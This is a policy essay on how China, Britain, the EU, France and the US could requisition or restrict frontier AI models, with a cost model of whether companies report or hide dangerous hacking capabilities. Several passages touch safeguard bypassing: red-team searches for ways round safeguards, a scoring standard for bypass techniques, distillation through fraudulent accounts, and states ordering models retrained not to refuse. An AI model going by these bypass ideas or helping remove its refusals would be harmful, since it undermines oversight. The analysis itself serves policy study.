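The analogy largely fails for closed models. Customs investigated Zimmermann for three years while his program continued to spread, whereas Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. The Snuffle source code filled fewer than four printed pages, so almost any competent programmer could copy or rewrite it, but rebuilding a frontier model from a published description takes a great deal of computing power. Foreign encryption was often as good as American encryption by the late 1990s. Open models still trail closed ones by some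 months, so restricting a closed model can have some effect for that long.

The small number of producers also makes voluntary review more practical. Wallerstein thought such review suited cryptography because the field had a few dozen researchers, an expert agency to read their work, and few papers that caused concern. Frontier AI has even fewer producers, and governments now have capable testers. But the NSA flagged only two of about 46 papers, whereas almost every new frontier model is likely to be better at hacking than the last. Reviewers would have to object much more often, which would give companies more reason to stop cooperating.

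Intrusion software is a closer precedent than encryption for the defensive value of hacking models. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and the NSA objected that it would lose access to foreign messages. A hacking model can damage other people's systems directly, which gives a government a stronger reason to restrict it. But defenders need it for the same reason they need exploits. Wassenaar's members eventually exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response for this reason. A similar exemption in Lutnick's first letter would have spared defenders much of the disruption, although Commerce would still have needed a way to verify that those claiming it were defenders.

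## Powers to requisition or restrict models outside the United States

China and France have much broader requisition laws than any left in the US Code. Britain can give itself almost any power in an emergency. The European Union can order a model off its market but has no power to take one for its own use.

### China

#### Mobilisation

China revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law, which governs how the state turns civilian resources to military use, on 28 August 2026, with effect from 1 October. The National People's Congress's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), published in April, sets out the procedure. If China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened, the legislature's Standing Committee decides on full or partial mobilisation, and the President issues the order. If the threat is direct and needs an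 immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act at once and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) suggests that the reference to a direct threat lets Beijing use the law short of war. But the 2010 version already allowed its use in such an emergency. The mention of development interests looks like the bigger change, because a serious trade or technology dispute could threaten them.

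After mobilisation, local governments at county level and above can requisition civilian resources if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The April draft defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which clearly includes servers. Model weights fit that definition less well. The draft's supply rules fit them better because they oblige companies that provide technology, data or software for military research and production to put that work first. Hoffman concludes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the law treats models like Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilise.

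If the armed forces need a requisitioned resource altered, Chinese law requires whoever is assigned the work to follow the military's specification and deliver on time. If a model counts as a civilian resource, China could therefore order its developer to retrain it not to refuse requests. It is doubtful that the US Defense Production Act allows such an order. Chinese officials can fine a company that resists and force it to do the work.

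China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the adopted version of the law includes expropriation as well as requisition. In Chinese law, requisition gives the state temporary use of property, while expropriation transfers ownership. The difference matters little for an AI model because the state can copy the model before returning it.

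The law may also cover foreign companies. Yang Tai-yuan, a Taiwanese security specialist quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, thinks it lets Beijing take property from any company operating in China. Beijing would find few American frontier models there, since developers such as Anthropic block access from China.

#### Help without mobilisation

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies in peacetime. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and assist intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. They could ask Moonshot to run an unrestricted version of Kimi K3 against a foreign network, and no court would have to approve the request. Article 17 also lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and premises, but it does not mention software.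 Obstructing their work can lead to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution if it amounts to a crime.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist extends. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued in 2018, in a declaration for Huawei, that Chinese law does not let the state make a company plant backdoors in its equipment. The American law professor Donald Clarke replied that the wording of the law matters little if a company cannot realistically refuse the state or sue it. Clarke's argument is stronger for an AI company, because it also needs the state's goodwill to get computing power and permission to launch products.

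This dependence makes seizure less necessary. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing prefers to steer its labs through procurement, registration rules and access to computing power, because a takeover could drive away the researchers who make the labs useful. Under China's 2023 registration rules, developers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, and in practice regulators decide whether a service can launch.

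#### Reports of software flaws

Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply software or hardware in China have had two days to report a newly discovered flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers need official agreement to publish a flaw before a fix is available, and they may not share undisclosed flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese version of Project Glasswing could therefore tell Microsoft about an undisclosed flaw in Windows but could not warn a German bank that uses Windows.

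By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It does not require them to report every flaw they find, so it gives governments far fewer zero-days.

In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a huge number of programs. The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Alibaba Cloud's legal duty to report was debatable because Log4j was Apache's product, but officials apparently expected reports even in such cases.

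In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and suggested that the rule might help the government stockpile them. This is good evidence that the intelligence service has access to the reports, but it does not prove that any particular attack began with a compulsory report.

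Frontier models make the rule more valuable to the state. A Chinese software company that uses a model to search its own code for vulnerabilities must report any it finds to the ministry within two days, often before it can finish a fix. The government therefore gets some of the model's most useful output without requisitioning the model.

#### The draft export list

On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them relate to AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that exporters must register specified exports in advance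 while the final catalogue is pending.

荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft would restrict a general model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core national data.

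The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The published version of Kimi K3 is exempt, even though the model has more than two trillion parameters, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is not. It is unsettled whether the rules cover the first release of a strong model whose weights are still private. The developer might argue that publication takes the weights outside the rules, and the ministries might reply that the first upload is an export. American lawyers face much the same question about unreleased weights.

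AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft covers deployment of restricted models abroad but excludes use through an API. The United States restricted API use in Lutnick's June letter, but Beijing could not use the proposed list to order a similar shutdown.

The draft does cover sales of a company or its technology to foreigners. 荣 links this to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to a sale to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The Jerusalem Post reports that new investment rules also bar companies from transferring export-banned technology by sending technical staff abroad. Those rules could stop a developer's engineers from rebuilding its model in another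 country.

### The United Kingdom

#### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the UK government make temporary regulations in an emergency. An emergency can be war, terrorism, or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services, communications or the supply of money. A cyberattack that stopped hospitals or bank payments could qualify.

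The monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, with some exceptions, and the Act expressly allows them to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property, but the regulations could avoid that problem by requiring a company to hand over its weights.

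Ministers can make these regulations only if the need is urgent, existing law is inadequate or too slow, and the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Anyone who disobeys them risks up to three months in prison. Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the coronavirus pandemic, and they would find it very hard to justify using it to get a better hacking tool for routine intelligence work.

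#### Notices to operators

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is a more practical way to compel supply. Section 252 lets a Secretary of State give a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom a national security notice. The notice can require the operator to provide services that help an intelligence agency work more securely or effectively. The Secretary of State must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it.

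The Act defines an operator broadly enough to include providers of services that help people create or store messages sent over a network, so a company offering a chatbot probably qualifies. The government could then try to require the company to give GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, priority access to a model. The main purpose of the notice could not be something that needs a warrant, so GCHQ would still need separate authority to hack a particular target.

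A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the ability to assist with interception and other warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator applied. According to press reports, the Home Office used one in January 2025 to demand access to iCloud backups that Apple had encrypted so that even it could not read them. For an AI model, a notice would be more useful for reading what people ask the model than for obtaining its capabilities.

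Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users in February and challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance complaints. In April the tribunal refused to keep even the bare details of the case secret. Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, said in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice covering only British users' data.

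An AI company could respond to a notice by withdrawing its product from Britain, as Apple did. That would defeat a notice that depended on British customers having access, but it would do less to protect a developer such as Google DeepMind, because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London.

#### Stopping a transfer

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the UK government can block or unwind a deal that gives someone control of a sensitive company or asset. Assets include software, trade secrets and other valuable information. Before making an order, the minister must reasonably believe that the deal creates a national security risk and that the order is necessary and proportionate.

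In July 2022, the British government issued its first order blocking a deal, which stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could probably stop a British developer from licensing its weights to a foreign buyer in the same way. But it could not easily stop a public launch, because customers who send requests to a model do not gain control of it.

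The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control electronic transfers of technology. Section 8 bars them from restricting scientific communication or the publication of information unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. British law is therefore clearer than Chinese law about unreleased weights. Ministers could restrict a first upload, but they would have to justify the restriction.

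### The European Union

Of these jurisdictions, the EU has the clearest statutory power to stop a model's release. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the market. The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

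These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after model providers' main duties took effect. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties for those models.

The Commission can also demand access to a model through an API, or to its source code, in order to evaluate the model. It cannot use this access to find flaws for a cyber agency. It also cannot withdraw a model that a company is still developing and has not put on the EU market. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so national armed forces could keep using a model that the Commission had withdrawn from sale.

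The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation that has applied since May 2026, is the EU's nearest equivalent to the Defense Production Act. Once the Council, where national ministers meet, has declared an internal market emergency, the Commission can ask companies established in the EU to prioritize certain orders if crisis-relevant goods run short. A company can decline if it gives reasons, and must prioritize the orders only if it accepts.

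This is much weaker than an American rated order, which a company must normally accept. The regulation also excludes defence-related products, and it focuses on goods, so it is poorly suited to API access. Apart from the compulsory patent licences that the Commission can grant in a crisis, the EU therefore leaves real requisition to its member states.

### France

France rewrote the requisition rules in its defence code in August 2023. Article L. 2212-1 allows the government to requisition any person or company and all necessary goods and services. It can do so to counter a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the population, French territory or state institutions, or to meet France's international defence commitments. The Council of Ministers, which the President chairs, authorises requisitions by decree, but in urgent cases a simpler decree is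 enough if national defence requires it. The government can requisition only if it has no other adequate means available in time.

Unlike an American lawyer, a French minister would not have to decide whether a model is an article, a material or a service. If Mistral, an AI developer in Paris, held the only suitable model, the government could take the servers and weights as goods or order the company to run the model as a service. The government's power to requisition persons could also extend to Mistral's engineers, whereas the US Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts.

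The condition about other means is the best defence for a developer whose rivals sell something similar. The government can also use another part of the code to make defence contractors fill military orders first, which may meet its needs without requisition.

The French government could use the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation to stop a French company from exporting model weights. Article 9 lets a member state control exports of unlisted technology on grounds of public security. France used it in February 2024 to control exports of quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. It could presumably do the same for unpublished weights, though this would not stop sales within the EU.

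### Payment and review

| Power | What the owner receives | How the owner can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese mobilisation | Fair and reasonable compensation for direct losses | A suit over the requisition or the payment, but not over mobilisation itself |
| Chinese request for intelligence help | Payment for requisitioned property, but no set price for other help | A complaint to a higher authority |
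| Chinese refusal of an export licence | Nothing | Administrative reconsideration or a suit |
| British emergency regulations | Whatever the regulations provide | Judicial review, including on human rights grounds |
| British notice to an operator | A contribution towards costs | Ministerial review, then the tribunal |
| British order blocking a deal | Nothing as of right | Judicial review, normally within 28 days |
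| EU withdrawal of a model | Nothing | The EU's courts |
| EU priority request | A fair price | Refusal with reasons, or the EU's courts |
| French requisition | Direct, material and certain losses | The administrative courts, which can suspend a measure urgently |

A right to sue offers less protection in China than the table suggests. Domino Theory notes that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party, and a judge is unlikely to rule against the army during a mobilisation on the grounds that model weights are not goods. French judges can act within days, but the government can copy a model within hours, before a court intervenes.

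China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) sets the same standard of compensation as the mobilisation law. Under this standard, as under the French one, a company would find it hard to recover the value of customers who leave while the state has the model. An American company could at least try to claim for that loss under *Kimball Laundry*.

In Britain, Parliament can cancel a right to compensation retroactively. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords held that the Crown had to pay for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament passed the War Damage Act the next year to cancel the claim. The European Convention on Human Rights now makes it harder to take property without payment, although the compensation can be below market value.

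### A European agency and an American model

Suppose ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wants to use an American company's model to search hospital software for flaws. The company runs the model in Virginia and has a sales office in Paris. It refuses to add ANSSI to its list of approved users, and the French government issues a requisition decree.

The decree binds the Paris office, but the sales staff there cannot approve new users and have no copy of the weights, so ANSSI would not get the model by taking their laptops. French officials cannot enforce the decree in Virginia without American consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated the rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927: a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

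France could still order the American parent company to provide access and punish it in France for refusing. In a similar case, Belgium's highest court ruled in 2015 that Yahoo had to give prosecutors data identifying email users because it actively did business in Belgium, even though it had no office there. That precedent gives France limited support, because Yahoo had to hand over a few records, whereas ANSSI wants continuing use of a service. France could collect fines from the company's French bank accounts and customers, but the company could respond by closing its Paris office.

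If the company also runs the model in a data centre near Paris, the French government can requisition the machines. But if the company encrypts the weights and keeps the keys in the United States, ANSSI may get only an unreadable file. The company could also delete the weights remotely if it learned of the requisition in advance. If the data centre is in Frankfurt, the French decree does not apply, and Germany would have to act under its own law.

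The European Commission has more power over the company, but it cannot force the company to offer the model to ANSSI or any other customer the company has rejected. It can restrict the model on the EU market wherever the servers are, because the AI Act covers foreign providers that sell there, but removing the model from that market would not help ANSSI.

American law might also forbid what France demands. Under an export order like Lutnick's letter of June 2026, the company would need a US licence to let French officials use the model. A French decree would not be a defence against an American prosecution, so the company would probably obey the government that controls its headquarters and servers.

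A Chinese supplier would be no easier to compel. According to a Shenzhen trade-promotion centre's weekly bulletin of 24 August 2026, China's justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in its cross-border investigation of the retailer JD.com. Beijing would probably object at least as strongly to a French order for an unpublished Chinese model.

ANSSI could still persuade the American company to sell it access, or ask the US government for help. It could also download an open-weight model and run it on French machines, but that model would be some months behind the best closed models.

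## How the threat of requisition changes what AI companies do

An AI company can adapt to the risk of a government order long before it receives one. That risk can affect whether the company tests a model for dangerous capability, whether it reports the results, how it releases the model, and where and in what it invests. A company may cooperate on one of these decisions and hold back on another. The evidence from 2026 is indirect, because the US government is not known to have requisitioned a model.

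### The decision to report

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can break into well-defended networks. If the company tells the government, officials may restrict the model. If it keeps quiet, they may find out anyway, restrict the model and punish the company for hiding it.

Let p be the chance of restriction after a report, and L the company's loss from restriction. Let q be the chance that officials discover concealment, and F the penalty for it. A company that wants only to minimise its expected loss reports if

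p × L ≤ q × (L + F)

With p = 0.5, L = $60 million, q = 0.2 and F = $50 million, reporting costs the company $30 million on average and concealing costs $22 million, so the company conceals. The government can reverse that choice by compensating companies that report and are then restricted, or by raising the penalty for concealment.

| Policy | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | What the company does |
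|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $30 million | $22 million | Conceals |
| $20 million in compensation for restricted companies that reported | $20 million | $22 million | Reports |
| Penalty raised to $100 million | $30 million | $32 million | Reports |

The compensation encourages disclosure only if companies that concealed do not get it. If every restricted company received $20 million, the expected cost of concealment would fall to $18 million, and the company would still keep quiet.

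A fixed penalty deters concealment less as models become more valuable. If restriction would cost the company $120 million, reporting costs $60 million on average and concealment only $44 million, even with the $100 million penalty. This is a reason to tie penalties to company size. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations. The framework would also make concealment easier to discover by protecting employees who report safety risks and giving outside evaluators access to a developer's most capable models. One of its options would let the regulator act only on listed violations, which might make companies less afraid to report.

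If the law does not require a report, F is zero unless officials find some other way to punish the company. When F is zero, the company reports only if discovery is at least as likely as restriction would be after a report. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) applies similar reasoning to biology and predicts that executives who found dangerous biological capabilities in a new model "might think twice about approaching the administration" if nothing compelled them to. Companies have a reason to tell officials less if officials react only to the risks they happen to hear about.

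#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a company already knows what its model can do. A company can avoid deciding whether to report its model's capabilities by not testing for them, but this is risky because it also needs the tests to build safeguards and reassure customers.

The formula also treats restriction as equally costly whenever it comes. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), says that developers recoup a significant share of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If officials take six months to discover the concealment, the company has already earned much of that money, so the formula understates the incentive to conceal.

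Companies also have reasons to report a model's dangerous capabilities to the government. If a company reports them, the government may help test the model and may trust the company more next time. An attack using a model whose dangers a company had hidden could ruin the company, whatever the legal penalty. Many employees would also object to hiding the dangers, and some might leak them.

### Testing and disclosure in 2026

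The large developers did not visibly cut back on testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that an automated search for ways round the model's safeguards used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 such chips running for a year. OpenAI also published results that could have alarmed officials, including that Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it had not produced a complete working attack by itself. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5 by moving staff from other teams.

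This is good evidence that the threat did not stop testing. It is weaker evidence that the threat had no effect, because companies choose which tests to publicise and none would announce that it had decided against running one.

Both companies also gave the government information before release. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and told them which partners would join its limited launch. When the Commerce Department lifted the June export order, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that materially advance national-security capabilities, and to the safeguards. It also offered staff to work with government testers, computing power for their research, and an early look at its reports on malicious activity. Fear of an export order may explain why Anthropic offered so much more in June, but not why the cooperation began, since by the company's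 own account these promises built on nearly two years of joint testing.

The June episode also suggests that a company cannot easily conceal what a released model can do. Researchers at Amazon wrote the report that led to the order, and other partners and customers can also find what a developer missed or left out. A model used only by the developer's staff is much easier to hide, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from such internal use. The temptation to conceal is therefore probably greatest for models that outsiders have never tried. Leicht and Phillips-Robins cite no company that has done this, though they could not have known of a case where concealment succeeded.

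Companies may also say less about risk in public. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of official statements, social media posts and articles. In 2026, about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or its chief executive concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and its chief executive. The count does not show that Anthropic helped to bring the ban on itself, as critics alleged, because the company had been fighting the Pentagon since February and would naturally have written more about restrictions. OpenAI said far less about risk and still had to limit its own release two weeks after the order. Executives at other companies may still believe the critics and write less candidly about what their models can do.

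### How companies release models

The clearest change in behaviour came when OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the same announcement, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. It said it had agreed because this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The request clearly changed the launch, whether or not OpenAI also feared an export order.

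In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball calls the administration's voluntary review a de facto licensing regime. He says that companies had no known standard to adapt to, because even the administration did not know which safety standards would satisfy it. Ball has an interest here, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he was leaving the foundation to build a policy team at OpenAI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who have no such tie, also suspect that approval depends at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. If that is right, a developer that wants to release a model has reason to shift spending from safeguards to lobbying.

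Anthropic responded by starting to draft a standard itself, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for scoring techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A technique would score low on the first measure if weaker public models can already do what it unlocks. Anthropic had argued against the June order on the same grounds, so officials who adopted the score would be accepting much of the company's case in advance.

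Companies could also respond in two more drastic ways, though both remain predictions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that seemingly arbitrary regulations invite "gaming, selective compliance". A developer might keep its best model for its own staff, which would also help it refuse an order under the Defense Production Act. Or it might publish the weights early, since export controls largely stop applying to published software, but that would be a desperate step for a company that depends on API sales.

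### The hold-up problem

In economics, a hold-up problem arises when a company spends money on something it cannot easily put to another use. Another party with power over the asset can then demand better terms, and the company has to accept any offer that beats abandoning the asset. A company that expects this invests less, even in projects that would have benefited both sides.

Suppose a company can train a model for $1 billion and expects to earn $1.3 billion from it after running costs. If the government takes the model, it will pay the company $400 million. If the chance of requisition is 20%, the company expects to receive $1.12 billion and goes ahead. At 40%, it expects only $940 million, which is less than the training cost, so it drops the project and the state has no model to take. The threat would not deter the company if it could count on full compensation for its lost income.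 But courts may award less, and an export order brings no automatic payment.

Ball's points suggest that AI companies are especially exposed. A developer has only a few months to earn most of its money, so the government can do serious damage just by delaying a release. The companies building data centres are also counting on a worldwide market. Ball doubts that anyone would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve only a hundred government-approved customers.

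A developer can try to invest in less sensitive products, but that is difficult when models get better at hacking as they improve at coding and reasoning in general. It could also build in another country, but it would then face that country's requisition laws.

#### When state involvement encourages investment

A government can also make investment safer by promising to buy access, lending money for data centres, giving a developer priority over other buyers of computing power, or helping to protect the weights from foreign spies. In the example with a 40% chance of seizure, suppose the government signs a contract to pay a further $500 million if it takes the model. The company's expected income rises from $940 million to $1.14 billion, and the project goes ahead.

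Guaranteed demand also affects what companies build. A developer with a large contract for offensive tools has a reason to make its next model better at attacking networks, whatever its commercial customers want. The contract also makes the developer easier to pressure with a supplier ban.

#### What investors did

Anthropic found it easier to raise money after the Pentagon's threats in February 2026, contrary to the hold-up argument's prediction. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* places the jump to nearly $1 trillion in late May, about three months after the threats. By November, after the export order and a court defeat over the supplier ban, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its planned share sale.

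These figures show that the threat did not drive investors away. It may still have lowered the company's value, and a target valuation is not a price anyone has paid. Government business does not explain the boom either. Anthropic's largest reported Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3% of what it raised in that round. Investors were evidently betting on commercial demand, which outweighed both the risk of state action and the value of government contracts.

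In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the supplier ban and related orders may cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", and that measures like the June order could recur (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the Pentagon dispute (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), and says its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers think possible than of what its managers expect.

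In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks investors may face a risk that Anthropic's prospectus omits. After the share sale, a trust will hold one share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold another with 50.1% of the general vote. Neither share carries a claim on profits, so Porcaro argues that a government could seize both, control Anthropic, and owe far less than $1.4 trillion. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares and might struggle to claim compensation, because they bought into a company whose directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit.

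That would be closer to nationalisation than to requisition of a model. Porcaro admits that the approach is novel, that courts might be sceptical, and that engineers might leave. The government would also need legal authority for the seizure. Any effect on companies is speculative for now, but if investors took the possibility seriously, they would pay less for shares in any AI company with a similar structure, and founders would have a reason to spread control more widely.

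### Foreign staff

The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it affected how the company could organise its research. DW cites a New York Times report that the order could keep staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain from using the models.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A company that followed this advice might keep separate teams, give foreign researchers access only to older models, hire fewer foreign researchers, or move sensitive work to an office that a future order would be less likely to disrupt. The advice shows that the firm's lawyers took the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that companies have reorganised their staff. Any such change would hurt companies because the industry depends heavily on foreign-born engineers.

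### Protest, lawsuits and support for new laws

Anthropic sued the government in two courts over the supplier ban but left the lawsuit over the export order to a customer. It complied with the export order the evening it arrived, protested in public and, according to Fortune (2026), sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against it.

Anthropic most likely negotiated over the export order, rather than suing as it did over the supplier ban, because the losses came faster. Under the supplier ban, it lost government business but could keep selling to everyone else during a long case. The export order took its two newest models away from every customer at once. Anthropic got both back in under three weeks by negotiating, whereas it waited more than five months for a final judgment in California. Companies may therefore be least likely to challenge the most damaging orders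 in court.

Refusing the government can also improve a company's reputation with the engineers it wants to recruit, a benefit that neither the reporting calculation nor the hold-up argument includes. Semafor reports that most of Anthropic's earlier fights with the White House, including its stand on autonomous weapons, had this effect. The June order was different because it removed an important product while the company was preparing to sell shares.

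Throughout, Anthropic supported giving the government more power by statute. Two days before the order, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Its *Advanced AI Framework* sets out how this might work. In one version, the regulator would have to ask a court for a ban, though it could impose a temporary one itself if catastrophe was imminent. The regulator would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could appeal quickly.

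Anthropic held this position before the threat of requisition, so it did not begin as a frightened request for gentler treatment. The company had already endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protects whistleblowers and imposes financial penalties. It noted that it and many of its competitors already did most of what the bill required, so the law would require few changes. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggests that the company may eventually benefit from the June order, because the rushed process left the industry wanting more predictable rules.

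### Soft nationalisation

Much of what happened in 2026 fits a thesis known as soft nationalisation. Its proponents expect the US government to gain control of frontier AI gradually, through inspections, limits on customers, security rules, control of computing power and perhaps shareholdings, and to take over whole companies only as a last resort. They argue that policymakers believe private competition keeps the United States ahead, that buying out companies the size of Google would be impractical, and that the government can control the uses that matter for national security without owning the developer.

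Early access for officials, nationality limits on users and the outside auditors promised in September all look like steps of this kind. But companies also led the government to scale back some of its controls. President Trump cut a planned review of new models from 90 days to 30 after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI development, according to the R Street Institute. The Commerce Department also withdrew its export order after negotiating with Anthropic.

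Some critics think the thesis underestimates the likelihood of full nationalisation, because obstacles that look prohibitive today might matter little to a government convinced that one model could decide a war. Proponents reply that officials will probably try milder measures for some years first, and that ownership would add little to the control those measures provide.

The term is also too broad. It covers both ordinary safety inspections and a government majority on the board, so almost any new rule could count as confirmation. It also obscures whether the owner can still refuse, which affects how a company responds. A developer that expects gradual control has reason to bargain over each new rule, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly did in 2026, while one that expects a sudden takeover has more reason to hide what its models can do and move its weights out of the government's reach.

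## How requisition affects allies and rivals

Supporters of national control say that taking or restricting a frontier model gives a state a lasting advantage. Critics say it drives other states to arm themselves or build their own models. Almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns restriction rather than requisition.

### Does control give a lasting advantage?

Controlling a cyber-capable model gives a state a lasting advantage only if the model is well ahead of anything a rival has and the rival can neither copy nor steal it. A state that wants to use the model for attack also needs the rival to be slow to fix its networks.

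#### The gap between American and Chinese models

AISI's estimate that the leading open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months comes from two results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind, but that estimate covers other skills besides hacking.

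These comparisons end just before the jump in exploit-writing ability from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview that worried governments. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the leading US models on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The US models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. The assessment was preliminary, but the difference is too large to be chance. AISI warns that its 4-to-7-month figure does not predict how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview.

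Published models do not show exactly what each state has, because developers in both countries may hold stronger models that they have not released. The gap between the two governments could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between published models.

#### Distillation and theft

A rival can close part of the gap by distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory council, thinks distillation almost certainly helped Chinese labs catch up (*Dependence Day?*, 2026). It adds that Fable 5 slowed itself down when someone seemed to be using it to train a "student" model.

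The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at exploits. That would make sense if Anthropic's safeguards had blocked most of the answers Kimi K3 could have learned exploits from. If so, a state could slow the spread of hacking skill by restricting those answers, without taking the whole model off the market. Requisitioning a copy would not slow distillation while the company kept selling API access.

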